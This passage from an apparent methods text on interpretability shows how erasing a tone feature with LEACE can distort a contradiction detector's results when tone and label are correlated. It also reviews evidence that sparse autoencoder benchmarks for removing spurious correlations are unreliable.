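Erasing tone can also make a model that ignored tone look like one that relied on it, if tone and the relation are correlated in the data used to fit the erasure. Suppose an activation has one number for the relation and a second for tone, each 1 or −1 as in the residualizing example. LEACE, fitted to the 1,000 invented pairs to erase tone, sets the second number to zero and, like residualizing, subtracts 0.6 × tone from the first. That leaves 0.4 for negative contradictions and 1.6 for positive ones. A model that used only the first number would become less certain on aligned items and more certain on conflict items. If its activations were noisy, its accuracy would also fall on aligned items and rise on conflict items, as expected of a model that relied on tone.

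He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a general version of the problem. In the invented data, 80% of negative sentences and 20% of positive ones are contradictions. If tone made no difference to the average activation within contradictions or within agreements, the averages for negative and positive sentences would differ by

0.6 × (average for contradictions − average for agreements)

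This is zero only if contradictions and agreements have the same average, in which case no linear classifier can tell them apart. So an eraser fitted to such data cannot hide tone both overall and within each label and still keep a linear signal for the relation.

He and colleagues confirmed this on images. After they used LEACE to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Their alternative removes the differences within each diagnosis and recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. On the invented pairs, it would remove only the second number, as would ordinary LEACE fitted to a crossed set.

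Neither method can fully separate features that overlap inside the model. If the sentiment and relation directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing the sentiment direction shortens the relation direction by 20%. The researcher should report this similarity alongside the change in accuracy.

### Removing spurious features with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognizable concept, which would let them delete the directions for tone and keep the rest.

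Spurious correlation removal measures how well deleting SAE features removes a probe's bias. The tester trains a deliberately biased probe, for example on data where every doctor is male, deletes the features most closely linked to gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. For contradiction, the tester would train the probe only on aligned pairs, delete the tone features, and test the probe on conflict items.

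In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the test using artificial activations with known features. A perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. The correlation between the score and how well an SAE had recovered the true features was 0.65 when the test deleted 10 features but −0.64 when it deleted 500. In a real language model, the 500-feature score also fell as the SAEs trained. Another test, which trains a probe on a handful of SAE features, was more reliable but still distinguished poorly between similar SAEs.

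*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that interventions on such features often affect several behaviours at once and work on some inputs but not on similar ones. Chanin's results are about using spurious correlation removal to rank SAEs, so they don't show that deleting tone features would fail for a particular contradiction detector. To find out, a researcher would have to delete those features and measure the detector's accuracy on all four combinations of tone and relation, as well as on the unrelated task.
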